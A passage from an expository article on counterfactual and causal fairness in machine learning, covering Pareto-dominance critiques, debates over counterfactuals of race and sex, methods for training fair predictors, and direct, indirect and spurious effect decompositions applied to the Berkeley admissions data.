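The faithfulness assumption reconciles these results with Silva's counterexample. An algorithm that subtracts each group's mean uses A to cancel the effect of A on the score, and Silva describes this kind of cancellation as unfaithful. The equivalence with demographic parity therefore does not cover this algorithm. Anthis and Veitch suggest using existing tools for group fairness to enforce counterfactual fairness, but a tool that achieves parity by cancellation would violate the assumption that justifies using it.

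### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

The next objection is about the consequences of counterfactual fairness. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulate a college with 100,000 applicants and places for half of them. A third of the applicants belong to a group that has had fewer educational opportunities. These opportunities affect how well prepared an applicant is, opportunities and preparation both affect the test score, and preparation affects the chance of graduating. The admissions committee sees only each applicant's race and test score.

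The college's stakeholders want more graduates and a more diverse student body, but they disagree about how much diversity matters. For each of them, the value of admitting an applicant with record x is

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ · 1[x belongs to the disadvantaged group]

where the last factor is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and λ, which is zero or more, is the weight that the stakeholder gives to diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if the college could afford another policy that every stakeholder prefers.

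In this setting, counterfactual fairness requires the college to hold a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance of admission. If the college instead admitted the top-scoring half of each group, the disadvantaged group would still get about 16,700 places and more of the admitted students would graduate. The college could then move a few places from the weakest admitted students in the larger group to the strongest rejected applicants in the disadvantaged one. This policy would produce more diversity and more graduates than the lottery, so every stakeholder would prefer it, whatever their λ.

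Only a lottery can satisfy counterfactual fairness if an applicant might have had any score at all in the other group. Suppose one applicant has the highest chance of admission. Her chance must equal the average chance over all the records she might have had in the other group. None of those chances is higher than hers, so the average can equal hers only if every one of them does. Since she might have had any score, everyone in the other group must have the same chance as she does. Each applicant in her own group must match the other group's average, so their chances must equal hers too.

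The step about "any score at all" depends on the equation for the test score, which includes the product of opportunity and preparation. Because of that product, changing an applicant's group changes her score by an amount that varies from person to person. Without it, changing group would move every score by exactly eight points, and the college could satisfy the definition by setting two pass marks eight points apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect constant shifts to be rare in practice. They add that if the committee also knew applicants' ages, and age had no connection with race, a fair policy could select on age alone.

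Their argument also applies to Silva's example. With a correlation of 0.5, an applicant might have had any score in the other group, so a predictor computed from score and group is counterfactually fair only if it makes the same prediction for everybody. A predictor that relies on test scores can therefore be both useful and fair only if a person's actual score is highly informative about her counterfactual one, which is the assumption that no data can check.

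Nilforoshan and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost every distribution of applicants, every policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. They prove the same for versions that block only some of the routes from race to the decision, and for two criteria based on what would happen to applicants if admitted. One of these, counterfactual equalised odds, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.

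The proof compares the number of conditions a fairness criterion imposes with the number of thresholds the college can choose. A policy that is not dominated must set a threshold for each group and admit everyone above it, since otherwise the college could replace a weaker student with a stronger one from the same group, which everyone would prefer. The college can therefore choose only one number per group. The fairness criteria usually impose more conditions than that, and if the conditions happen to hold together, a slight change in the applicant pool makes them fail.

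As in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, "almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, here among all possible populations of applicants. For counterfactual fairness, Nilforoshan and colleagues also assume that the values an applicant would have in the two groups vary together smoothly and that neither value determines the other. A constant shift between the two values violates this assumption. The theorem therefore does not cover the additive models behind Level 3 predictors, and its "almost every" is not evidence that such models are rare in the world.

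The theorem also applies only to certain stakeholders' preferences. Stakeholders must agree on whether admitting a given applicant is better than leaving the place empty, and on how to rank applicants within each group, but they may disagree about the balance between groups. Anyone who thinks applicants have a right to the same decision in both worlds is excluded, because u(x) takes account only of who gets in. The theorem shows what would be lost in graduates and diversity by respecting that right. It cannot show that the loss outweighs the right, although few people who wanted fair admissions would be satisfied with a lottery.

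Silva answers complaints of this kind, without naming Nilforoshan and colleagues, by separating predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness restricts the information that goes into a prediction. A college can then combine the prediction with other aims, such as a minimum number of students from poor backgrounds. He writes that anyone who expects the criterion to deliver Pareto optimality by itself has "seriously misunderstood it". He admits that the original abstract, which speaks of fair decisions, encouraged the confusion.

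This reply answers the general theorem, which is about decisions, but not the lottery argument, which constrains predictions in the same way. Also, once the college uses race freely in the final step, its decisions, which applicants care about, may no longer be counterfactually fair.

Silva takes more seriously the worry that a fair decision can harm the person it is meant to help. If local customers are prejudiced against a business owner, a fair predictor may ignore the resulting risk of default, but the owner still faces that risk, and the loan may leave them in debt. Silva suggests spreading the cost of failure through public or charitable funds, or tax incentives for banks. For students, he suggests easier transfers to programmes that suit them better. Nilforoshan and colleagues would have institutions choose policies from the start by their expected results, including diversity. They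 concede that it is difficult to estimate those results and to find out what people want.

### Whether race or sex could have been different

Counterfactual fairness assumes that "had she been of another race" describes a definite situation. Anthis and Veitch give the example of Bob, a Black defendant whom a court's risk assessment rates as likely to reoffend. A White Bob might have been born to White parents, or his Black parents might themselves have been born to White parents. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in a different one. Each version changes different parts of Bob's record, so a predictor could be fair under one and unfair under another. Anthis and Veitch leave open which version to use.

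Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that whether a counterfactual can meaningfully change a person's race depends on what race is, and that no available account of race suits this use. Sceptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructivists hold that race is a position in a social hierarchy, created by history and power, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that one can alter this in a single person as if it were a trait. Race as a biological attribute would be easy to change in an equation, but they reject that view as scientifically outdated.

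Kasirzadeh and Smart's criticism is partly mistaken. They describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race and keeping everything else about the person the same, whereas Kusner and colleagues keep fixed only what race does not affect. But Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask how anyone knows what race does not affect, which the definition does not explain. They want designers to state which account of race they have adopted, whom they consulted and what harm the choice might do, but they do not call for a ban on counterfactuals.

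Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism that could be altered without changing the others. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants were admitted. The gap vanished within departments, and the overall gap arose because women more often applied to the competitive ones. The standard graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department and arrows from both to admission. Modularity implies that one could delete the first arrow without changing what sex is or its direct effect on admission.

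Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this with a graph in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass. Going to Mass is part of what makes someone a Catholic, so the relation is constitutive, not causal. Such a graph would imply that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue and Catholicism would otherwise be unchanged. They think sex works the same way, because part of what it means, socially, to be a man or a woman is that people treat mathematics as a subject for men.

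They support this with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and unkind. Most people would not consider this as wrong as sex discrimination, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics and towards certain careers, it would begin to look like discrimination. Sex discrimination is therefore a distinctive wrong because of the same social patterns that the graph treats as separate effects of sex.

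The argument is strongest against methods that block some effects of sex and keep others. Counterfactual fairness lets all the effects change together, but it still has to separate the protected attribute A from the background variables U. In the law-school model, a student's knowledge must be the same as it would have been had the student been of the other sex. That separation is hard to make if what a society counts as knowledge is tied to sex.

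Pearl and other defenders of causal models reply that a cause need not be something anyone can manipulate in practice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that their objection is not a practical one. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, and studying the ion is not a way to learn how water behaves. Silva calls this whole line of argument an "old favorite zombie". He grants that perhaps no single intervention changes all of the many aspects of race, but he thinks it does not follow that none of them is a cause. He points to work on the effects of obesity as a model for discussing such composite causes.

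The phrase "had she been of another race" could be treated as shorthand for several narrower interventions. Kasirzadeh and Smart report that Kusner and colleagues defend treating race as a cause partly by arguing that experimenters can change one aspect of it, such as perceived race. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention experiments that change the name on a job application. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people disagree about what it means to perceive someone's race. This objection seems too strict for the job application experiments, where researchers need to know only which name the employer saw.

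The narrower interventions have a different weakness because each captures only some of the effects of race on a person's life. Changing the name on an application does not change the applicant's test score or any effect race had on their schooling. To recover the full comparison, an analyst would have to list the occasions on which race mattered, such as a teacher's expectations, a landlord's refusal or an employer's first impression, and model each one. The counterfactual would then be much clearer, but its meaning would depend on the list, and two analysts with different lists could disagree about whether the same predictor was fair.

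## Training counterfactually fair predictors without a full causal model

The original algorithm requires the analyst to supply a complete causal model, and few banks or universities have one they would trust. Later methods each replace some of the analyst's knowledge with an assumption. Some need only part of the causal graph, some estimate what each person's record would have been with a different protected attribute, and one learns from simulated examples.

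*Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* gives an example of what a mistake in the graph can do. Race (A) affects education (X₁), education affects salary (Y), and salary affects the kind of car a person buys (X₂):

X₁ = A + U + ε₁, Y = X₁ + ε<sub>Y</sub>, X₂ = Y + ε₂

A predictor of salary computes w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + w<sub>A</sub>A. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises X₁ and X₂ by one each, so the prediction changes by |w₁ + w₂ + w<sub>A</sub>|. If the analyst reverses the last arrow, assuming that cars affect salaries, race has no effect on the car (X₂) in the graph, and the calculated change is only |w₁ + w<sub>A</sub>|. A predictor that uses only the car appears perfectly fair under that graph, although its prediction actually rises by w₂ when A changes from 0 to 1.

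The counterfactual gap is the difference between a person's prediction and the one she would have received with a different value of A. In a simulation, researchers write the equations themselves, so they know each person's true counterfactual record and can measure the gap directly. With real data, they have to compute that record from a model, often the one they used for training, so the measurement can miss errors in the model. The analyst with the reversed arrow, for example, would report a gap of zero. Therefore, only simulations can test whether a method achieves counterfactual fairness, and only for the kinds of world they simulate.

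### Using a partially known graph

Causal discovery algorithms use patterns of independence in data to rule out causal graphs that would produce different patterns. Usually several graphs remain, and they differ in the direction of some arrows. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) classify variables by whether they are descendants of the protected attribute A in these graphs. Definite descendants are descendants of A in every remaining graph, possible descendants are in some but not all, and definite non-descendants are in none. Their predictor Fair uses only definite non-descendants, so it is counterfactually fair if the true graph is among those remaining. A second predictor, FairRelax, also uses possible descendants, which improves accuracy but loses the guarantee of counterfactual fairness.

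There may be too many surviving graphs to list, so Zuo and colleagues prove a rule that sorts the variables without listing the graphs. To classify a variable T, the algorithm collects the neighbours of A through which a direct chain of arrows from A to T could begin. If there are none, T is a definite non-descendant. T is a definite descendant if A has a definite arrow into one of these neighbours, or if two of them are not connected to each other. If two unconnected neighbours both pointed into A, they would leave a recognisable pattern in the data, so at least one of the arrows must point out of A. In all other cases, T is a possible descendant.

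If nothing in the graph causes A, which is plausible for sex, every other variable is either definitely a descendant of A or definitely not one. The analyst then selects the same inputs as she would with the true graph. The result still assumes no hidden confounders and no selection bias, and the law-school survey may well have selection bias.

Zuo and colleagues tested the predictors on random linear models with 10 to 40 variables, where they knew the true counterfactuals. With 10 variables, the average gap was 0.288 for a predictor using all features, 0.200 for one without A, 0.023 for FairRelax and zero for Fair. The errors increased in the same order, at 0.62, 0.64, 1.03 and 1.14. Fair's error was almost twice the full predictor's, partly because nearly every variable descended from A in about a tenth of the random graphs.

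Fairness reduced accuracy much less on real records of 395 students taking mathematics. According to the discovery algorithm, sex affected only study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Leaving these out raised the error from 3.49 to 3.51 and cut the gap from 0.76 to zero. But the gap is zero only because sex affects none of the remaining inputs in the learned graph. With so few students, the algorithm could easily have missed a weak effect of sex on one of those inputs.

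This problem did not arise in the simulations because Zuo and colleagues derived each partial graph from the true one. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead learned the graphs from 2,000 simulated records. In their tests Fair had a gap of 0.05 to 0.07, presumably because the learned graphs contained errors.

Their own method, CF-ICG, keeps every variable. It trains an ordinary predictor, then calculates bounds on how much the predictions could change with A for each possible set of variables that A might affect. It then randomly alters some of the predictions, losing as little accuracy as possible, so that even the worst case is within a chosen limit, here 0.05. The limit applies to subgroups of people who share the values of a few chosen variables, so the guarantee is weaker than one based on each person's full record.

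The table compares the methods on simulated data with 20 variables, US census data, and COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants in Florida. On the census data, the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, and on COMPAS, whether a defendant will reoffend. Each cell gives accuracy, then the gap.

| Predictor | Simulated | Census income | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.857 / 0.211 | 0.787 / 0.193 | 0.683 / 0.232 |
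| A removed | 0.855 / 0.170 | 0.780 / 0.153 | 0.680 / 0.226 |
| FairRelax | 0.806 / 0.062 | 0.712 / 0.116 | 0.632 / 0.203 |
| Fair | 0.795 / 0.057 | 0.704 / 0.097 | 0.631 / 0.188 |
| CF-ICG | 0.835 / 0.044 | 0.753 / 0.043 | 0.652 / 0.048 |

CF-ICG does well in the simulation, where the true counterfactuals are known. For the two real data sets, Su and colleagues learned a set of possible graphs and treated one, picked at random, as the true graph. This tests whether CF-ICG works when it is unclear which graph in the set is correct, but not whether the set contains the real graph. The census accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because about 76 percent of people in that data set earn $50,000 or less. If the test data has the same proportion, predicting a low income for everyone would be perfectly fair and more accurate than CF-ICG.

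### Generating a counterfactual version of each record

A predictor can also use the variables that A affects and be trained to give the same prediction for their actual and counterfactual values. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) proposes one such method, called GCFN. The analyst only has to separate the mediators M, which A may affect, from the variables X, which it does not affect. Training has three parts.

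1. A neural network, the generator, takes a person's X, A and M and produces the mediators M′ that she would have had with the other value of A.
2. A second network, the discriminator, sees both sets of mediators and guesses which is real. The generator learns to make this guess fail.
3. The predictor h learns to minimise its prediction error plus λ(h(X, M) − h(X, M′))², a penalty for changing its answer between the two versions.

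A larger λ makes the predictor fairer and usually less accurate. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the remaining gap is no larger than the penalty plus a term for the generator's error. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the generator produces the right counterfactual.

Fooling the discriminator is not enough to ensure this. When a single mediator always rises, or always falls, with one background variable, the proof leaves two possible counterfactuals. Either the person keeps her percentile in the other group, or the order reverses, so that someone at the 90th percentile moves to the 10th. The two equations for the admissions test differed in this way. To address this, GCFN trains ten generators and penalises the largest change that any of them produces, but this does not guarantee that any of the ten produces the right counterfactual.

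The main test used 101,570 simulated law-school applicants with known counterfactuals and sex as the protected attribute. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues scored each method by its accuracy minus a multiple of its gap. GCFN beat seven baselines, including two versions of the original algorithm, by up to about 30 percent. However, the simulation gave the mediators' background variables a variance of only 0.01. People with the same X and A therefore differed so little that keeping the order and reversing it led to nearly the same counterfactual, so the test did not cover the case in which the guarantee is most doubtful.

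On the real COMPAS data, GCFN wrongly rated 35 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 42 percent for the risk score that the courts used. However, the share of reoffenders missed rose from 27 to 30 percent. Neither error rate measures counterfactual fairness. A newly trained model without GCFN's penalty might also have improved on the courts' score, so the comparison does not show what the penalty contributed.

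CLAIRE, the method in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, does not need the analyst to say which variables A affects. It also generates counterfactual records and penalises changed predictions, and it tries to exclude variables, such as the car, that are associated with the outcome but do not cause it. It identifies these variables by assuming that the outcome's relation to its direct causes is the same in every group, while other associations may vary. This assumption fails if employers pay one group less for the same education, a familiar form of discrimination. The paper concedes that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model, and presents CLAIRE as a way to reduce unfairness under general assumptions.

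### Averaging the two predictions

An institution that already has an accurate predictor may not need to retrain it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, run the existing predictor f on a person's actual record (x, a) and on her counterfactual record (x′, a′), and average the results:

f<sub>fair</sub>(x, a) = P(A = a) f(x, a) + P(A = a′) f(x′, a′)

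The weights are the two groups' shares of the population. Suppose the groups are equal in size and f returns the admissions test score. The candidate who scored 75, and would have scored 65 had she belonged to the other group, receives a prediction of 70. She would also have received 70 in the other group, because the formula averages the same two scores. Anthis and Veitch's predictor also averaged over the values of A, but it left the rest of the record unchanged.

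The average is fair for any f if the counterfactual records are correct. Zhou and colleagues prove that if f is the best unconstrained predictor, the average is also the most accurate fair predictor, assuming that U is independent of A and that X and U determine each other once A is known. In their proof, they fix a value of U. A fair predictor must then give both versions of a person the same prediction, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the weighted average of f's predictions for the two versions.

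The same reasoning gives the accuracy cost of perfect fairness. Compared with the best unconstrained predictor, the expected squared error rises by

P(A = 0) P(A = 1) · E<sub>U</sub>[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²]

The term in brackets is the effect of A on the recorded outcome for people with the same U. In the car insurance example, race had no effect on accidents, so fairness does not increase the prediction error. If discrimination lowers every woman's recorded success by 10 points and half the graduates are women, fairness increases the mean squared error by 0.25 × 100 = 25 squared points. No perfectly fair predictor can have a smaller increase under these assumptions. For classification with the standard logarithmic loss, the increase in expected loss is the conditional mutual information I(A; Y | U), which measures how much A reveals about Y once U is known.

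In theory, the best average equals the best prediction from U alone, so the original algorithm would do equally well with the true U and unlimited data. Averaging has an advantage in practice. In simulations with true counterfactuals, Zhou and colleagues found that both methods reached a gap of zero, as did a third method, which *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as averaging representations of the two records before making a prediction. Averaging the predictions had the lowest error of the three. When Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the counterfactual records, every method became less fair, but averaging the predictions remained the best.

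They also prove a limit on this damage. If the estimated counterfactual records are off by at most ε, and f changes by at most L for each unit of change in its input, the remaining gap is at most Lε. An analyst can find L by studying the predictor, but can't measure ε from real data because they don't contain the true counterfactuals.

Estimated records can also look unlike anything in the training data, and f may perform badly on them. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a version on both the real and the estimated records, giving each pair the same outcome. They tested it on artificial students generated by a model fitted to the law-school survey, with sex as the protected attribute, and hid the true counterfactuals from every method until the evaluation. This version had a lower error and a smaller gap than the original algorithm and the representation method. An ordinary predictor had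 an even lower error but the largest gap.

### Learning from simulated causal models

FairPFN puts the causal assumptions into its pretraining. Its developers generate many artificial data sets from random causal models, along with the outcomes that would have occurred without the protected attribute's influence. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns to predict these fair outcomes from the biased data. It can then make predictions directly on a new data set, without the user supplying a causal graph.

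Pretraining on simulations gives the network true answers to learn from, which no real data set could provide, but it doesn't guarantee correct answers for any particular bank or school. Different causal models can produce identical data, as the two admissions equations did, and the network's answer then depends on how often each kind of model appeared in pretraining. Tests on more simulated models can measure the network's average performance on models of that kind. On the law-school survey, a counterfactual gap has to be computed using a graph that the developers chose, so it measures agreement with that graph.

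### Equal predictions at the same level of ability

Generali Lince and colleagues prove that, in their causal model, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same value of a background variable, such as a student's knowledge K. The debate over demographic parity compared whole groups instead. They assume that K can be recovered exactly from the record and A. To compute a counterfactual, they keep a student's K but redraw at random everything else that affected her coursework, such as a distracting neighbour. Her counterfactual is therefore a random student in the other group with the same level of knowledge, which is a looser idea of "the same individual" than in the original definition.

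This equivalence gives a formula for the most accurate fair predictor. The formula takes a student's ordinary prediction and finds its percentile among members of her own group with the same K. It then finds the prediction at that percentile in every group, again at the same K, and averages these predictions, weighted by group size. Suppose a student's prediction is at the 80th percentile, which corresponds to a grade of 3.0 in her group and 3.4 in a second group of the same size. The fair predictor gives 3.2 to both her and a student at the 80th percentile of the second group.

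Few students share exactly the same K, so the method divides K into intervals. Students in a narrower interval are more similar, but there are fewer of them to compare. With the best width, the bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in proportion to n<sup>−1/3</sup>, where n is the number of records, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can estimate the ideal fair predictor at a faster rate.

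An institution can also accept some unfairness by mixing the fair prediction with the original one. An equal mixture keeps a quarter of the original unfairness and, in the ideal case, adds a quarter as much squared error as the fully fair prediction does.

In a simulation where K was known, the method removed the gap entirely, while a correction for overall demographic parity left a quarter of it. For the Black and White students in the law-school survey, Generali Lince and colleagues had to estimate K, once with the Level 2 causal model and once with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers. The table gives error and gap as multiples of those of the uncorrected predictor.

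| Predictor | Causal model: error / gap | Autoencoder: error / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fair K | 1.086 / 0.002 | 1.003 / 0.40 |
| Overall parity | 1.052 / 0.088 | 1.024 / 16.6 |
| Parity at each K | 1.054 / 0.009 | 1.002 / 0.20 |

When K, the estimate of students' knowledge, comes from the causal model, parity at each K removes 99 percent of the gap with almost the same error as overall parity. When K comes from the autoencoder, parity at each K removes 80 percent of the gap, while overall parity makes the gap more than sixteen times larger. Both columns describe the same students, so whether overall parity helps or harms them depends on which estimate of their knowledge is right, and the survey data are not enough to determine that.

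### Decisions that follow one another

Some systems make a series of decisions about the same person. In the PowERED study, a program chose each week whether a patient at risk of opioid misuse would receive a short automated call, a longer one or a call from a counsellor. It relied partly on patients' reports of pain. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. A program that ignores ethnicity could underestimate their pain and give them fewer calls from counsellors.

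A patient's counterfactual pain score this week depends on her counterfactual score last week, so the method works forwards in time. It finds the percentile of her actual score among patients with the same A, previous scores and previous call. It then finds the score at that percentile among patients with the other value of A, using her counterfactual scores from the week before. After doing this for every week, it gives the learning algorithm both versions of her scores and an average of the rewards, so that her actual A makes no difference to the input. The method holds her earlier calls fixed and does not estimate which calls she would have received with the other value of A.

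Matching percentiles is correct if each score rises strictly with a single background variable. This assumption is weaker than the additive errors that an earlier sequential method required, but it rules out the reversed order that GCFN has to guard against.

Zhang and colleagues measure the gap as the share of decisions that would change if A changed. In simulations with non-additive errors and known counterfactuals, their method had a smaller gap than every baseline except random choice, and the gap shrank as they increased the training data from 100 to 2,000 people. Its decisions earned less reward than those of programs that ignored fairness.

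For the 207 patients in PowerED, they estimated the counterfactuals with their own method so, as they acknowledge, the reported gaps depend on how good those estimates are. With ethnicity as the protected attribute, the gap was 0.46 for a program that used it, 0.17 for one that left it out, 0.18 for the earlier sequential method and 0.10 for their method. With sex, the gap was smaller for the program that left the attribute out (0.06) than for their method (0.09).

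In PowerED, the new method and random choice produced almost the same reward. With ethnicity as the protected attribute, the rewards were 57.26 and 56.92 respectively, and each varied by about 0.7 between runs. Choosing calls at random has a counterfactual fairness gap of exactly zero under any causal model, so on these data the clinic would gain little from the more elaborate method.

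## Separating direct, indirect and spurious effects

Choosing at random satisfies counterfactual fairness because it removes every effect of the protected attribute on a decision. Many people would want to remove only some of those effects. Few would defend a university department that rejects a woman it would have admitted if she were a man. But if women apply more often than men to departments that reject most applicants, the university will admit a smaller share of women even if nobody looks at an applicant's sex, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is unfair.

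*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) explains that discrimination law in the United States and Europe makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of the protected attribute itself. Disparate impact means harming a group through a rule that does not mention the attribute, and an employer can sometimes defend such a rule as a business necessity. A court applying either doctrine to a gap between groups needs to know how much of the gap arises in each way.

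Even a gap of zero can hide discrimination. In one example, being a woman raises an employee's performance by one unit, pay rises one for one with performance, and a biased manager adds one unit to every man's pay. Men and women then earn the same on average. Changing any employee's sex would leave their pay unchanged, so the pay rule is counterfactually fair, even though the manager pays every woman one unit less than a man who performs equally well.

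### A worked example

Suppose a university has two departments, and applicants choose one.

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 80% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| English | 20% | 70% | 20% | 25% |

The university admits 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 percent of men and 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 25 = 37 percent of women. The gap is 15 points in men's favour, although each department admits women at a higher rate. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

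If the women applied to the same departments as before but each department judged them as it judges men, the departments would admit 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32 percent of them. The direct effect of being a man is therefore 32 − 37 = −5 points. If the women also chose departments as men do, the rate would rise from 32 to 52 percent, so the indirect effect, through the choice of department, is +20 points. The two effects add up to the gap of 15 points.

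This example has no spurious effect because sex is associated with the other variables only through its effects on them. If the male applicants also happened to be older, but not because of their sex, and the university preferred older applicants, part of the gap would be spurious.

### Nested counterfactuals

Let A be gender, with a₀ for women and a₁ for men, and let W be the mediators and Z the confounders. Applicants with women's choices and men's treatment have the outcome Y<sub>a₁, W(a₀)</sub>, which is what a person's outcome would be if A were a₁ but the mediators took the values they would have had under a₀. This is a nested counterfactual because the counterfactual for Y contains the counterfactual value of W. Researchers apply the same idea to activations inside neural networks.

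The three effects, for people whose actual attribute is a₀, are as follows.

- **Direct effect:** DE = P(Y<sub>a₁, W(a₀)</sub> = 1 | a₀) − P(Y<sub>a₀</sub> = 1 | a₀)
- **Indirect effect:** IE = P(Y<sub>a₁, W(a₀)</sub> = 1 | a₀) − P(Y<sub>a₁</sub> = 1 | a₀)
- **Spurious effect:** SE = P(Y<sub>a₁</sub> = 1 | a₀) − P(Y<sub>a₁</sub> = 1 | a₁)

The spurious effect compares two groups of people under the same value of A, so any difference must come from how the groups already differed. Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim proved in 2018 that the gap is

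P(Y = 1 | a₁) − P(Y = 1 | a₀) = DE − IE − SE

Substituting the definitions confirms this. The terms for Y<sub>a₁, W(a₀)</sub> cancel, as do the terms for Y<sub>a₁</sub> given a₀, leaving men's rate under a₁ minus women's rate under a₀, which are the rates in the records. The formula subtracts IE and SE because they measure the change from a₁ back to a₀. In the worked example, it gives −5 − (−20) − 0 = 15. From here on, the indirect and spurious effects have their signs reversed, so that a positive number always adds to the gap.

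### The do-calculus and what it leaves out

Records don't contain these counterfactuals, so an analyst has to express them in terms of observable probabilities. Pearl's do-calculus does this for interventions, using three rules about blocked paths in the causal graph. A set of variables blocks a path if the path runs through one of them, except where two arrows on the path point into the same variable. That variable blocks the path unless the set contains it or something it affects.

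In the rules, R stands for variables that an intervention has already set, T for the variable in question and S for other observed variables.

1. **Dropping an observation.** P(y | do(r), t, s) = P(y | do(r), s) if R and S block every path between T and Y after the analyst deletes the arrows into R.
2. **Replacing an intervention with an observation.** P(y | do(r), do(t), s) = P(y | do(r), t, s) if R and S block every path between T and Y after the analyst deletes the arrows into R and the arrows out of T.
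3. **Dropping an intervention.** P(y | do(r), do(t), s) = P(y | do(r), s) if R and S block every path between T and Y after the analyst deletes the arrows into R and the arrows into T. The arrows into T stay if, with the arrows into R deleted, T affects a variable in S.

The adjustment formula from the drug example follows from these rules. Splitting the population by z gives

P(y | do(a)) = Σz P(y | do(a), z) P(z | do(a))

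If Z blocks all the confounding paths, the second rule turns P(y | do(a), z) into P(y | a, z). If A does not affect Z, the third rule turns P(z | do(a)) into P(z).

The rules cannot produce the nested counterfactual, because do(a) gives A a single value for everything A affects, whereas Y<sub>a₁, W(a₀)</sub> needs one value for the decision and another for the mediators. An extra assumption about counterfactuals fills the gap: among people with the same A and Z, Y<sub>a₁, w</sub> is independent of W<sub>a₀</sub> for every w. In the admissions example, this says that the department an applicant would choose as a woman carries no information about whether Chemistry, say, would admit her as a man. It allows the analyst to multiply the two probabilities:

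P(Y<sub>a₁, W(a₀)</sub> = 1 | a) = Σz,w P(Y<sub>a₁, w</sub> = 1 | a, z) P(W<sub>a₀</sub> = w | a, z) P(z | a)

If there are also no hidden confounders, the first factor equals P(y | a₁, z, w) and the second equals P(w | a₀, z). The same steps for Y<sub>a₀</sub>, followed by subtraction, give the direct effect:

DE = Σz,w [P(y | a₁, z, w) − P(y | a₀, z, w)] P(w | a₀, z) P(z | a)

With no confounders, this is the calculation that gave −5 points.

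The independence assumption is that a woman's choice of department, made as a woman, is independent of the decision a department would make about her if she were a man. Past records never contain both for one person. An experimenter could observe both by changing only the sex stated on a real application, but an analyst working from records has to assume they are independent.

The formula fails if an unrecorded factor affects both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose 80 percent of men and 30 percent of women apply to Chemistry and the rest apply to English. Every Chemistry applicant is admitted and every English applicant is rejected. If the choice of department determines admission, the whole 50-point gap is indirect. But the records would be identical if a central committee ignored the department and admitted the most confident 80 percent of men and 30 percent of women, and these were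 also the people who chose Chemistry. The gap would then be entirely direct, yet the formula returns a direct effect of zero in both cases. An analyst who suspects such a factor can sometimes still calculate bounds on the effects.

### The Berkeley admissions data

The invented university resembles Berkeley, where the overall admission gap was 9 points in men's favour. Plečko and Bareinboim use a gap of 14 points, which matches the figures for the six largest departments that textbooks usually reprint. They show that two opposite explanations could produce this gap. In one, sex has no direct effect, but 70 percent of men apply to departments whose admission rates are 70 points higher than the others', compared with 50 percent of women. In the other, the department makes no difference and being a man directly adds 14 points to the chance of admission. A record of which department each person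 applied to would distinguish the two explanations.

With the counts for the six departments and women's choices of department held fixed, the formula gives a direct effect of about −0.1 points, so the indirect effect accounts for the whole gap. Holding men's choices fixed instead gives a direct effect of about −7 points, a preference for women. Both results are correct descriptions of the same table. They differ mostly because of one department that admitted 82 percent of women and 62 percent of men. It received applications from 825 men but only 108 women, so it has much more weight in an average over men's choices than in one over women's. In the worked example, it made no difference whose choices were held fixed, because both departments preferred women by the same five points.

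An indirect effect may also be unfair. Schools may have steered girls away from mathematics, or the university may have given fewer places to the subjects that women preferred. The decomposition attributes the gap to the choice of department but doesn't explain that choice. It also assumes that sex is separable from its effect on that choice, an assumption that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

### The standard fairness model

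Drawing a full causal graph for a real data set is difficult. Plečko and Bareinboim offer a simpler template, the standard fairness model, in which the analyst only sorts the variables into four groups:

- the protected attribute A
- confounders Z, which A does not affect but which may be associated with it
- mediators W, which A may affect
- the outcome Y

Arrows run from A to W and Y, from Z to W and Y, and from W to Y. A two-headed arrow between A and Z represents an association, and the analyst does not have to explain how it arose. In the Florida court data, for example, race is associated with age and sex, although none of these causes the others. Kusner and colleagues assume no common causes, which would rule out a spurious effect.

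The three effects do not depend on the direction of the arrows within Z or within W, so the analyst does not need to know whether education affects occupation or the reverse. But the groups must not share hidden common causes, apart from those behind the association between A and Z.

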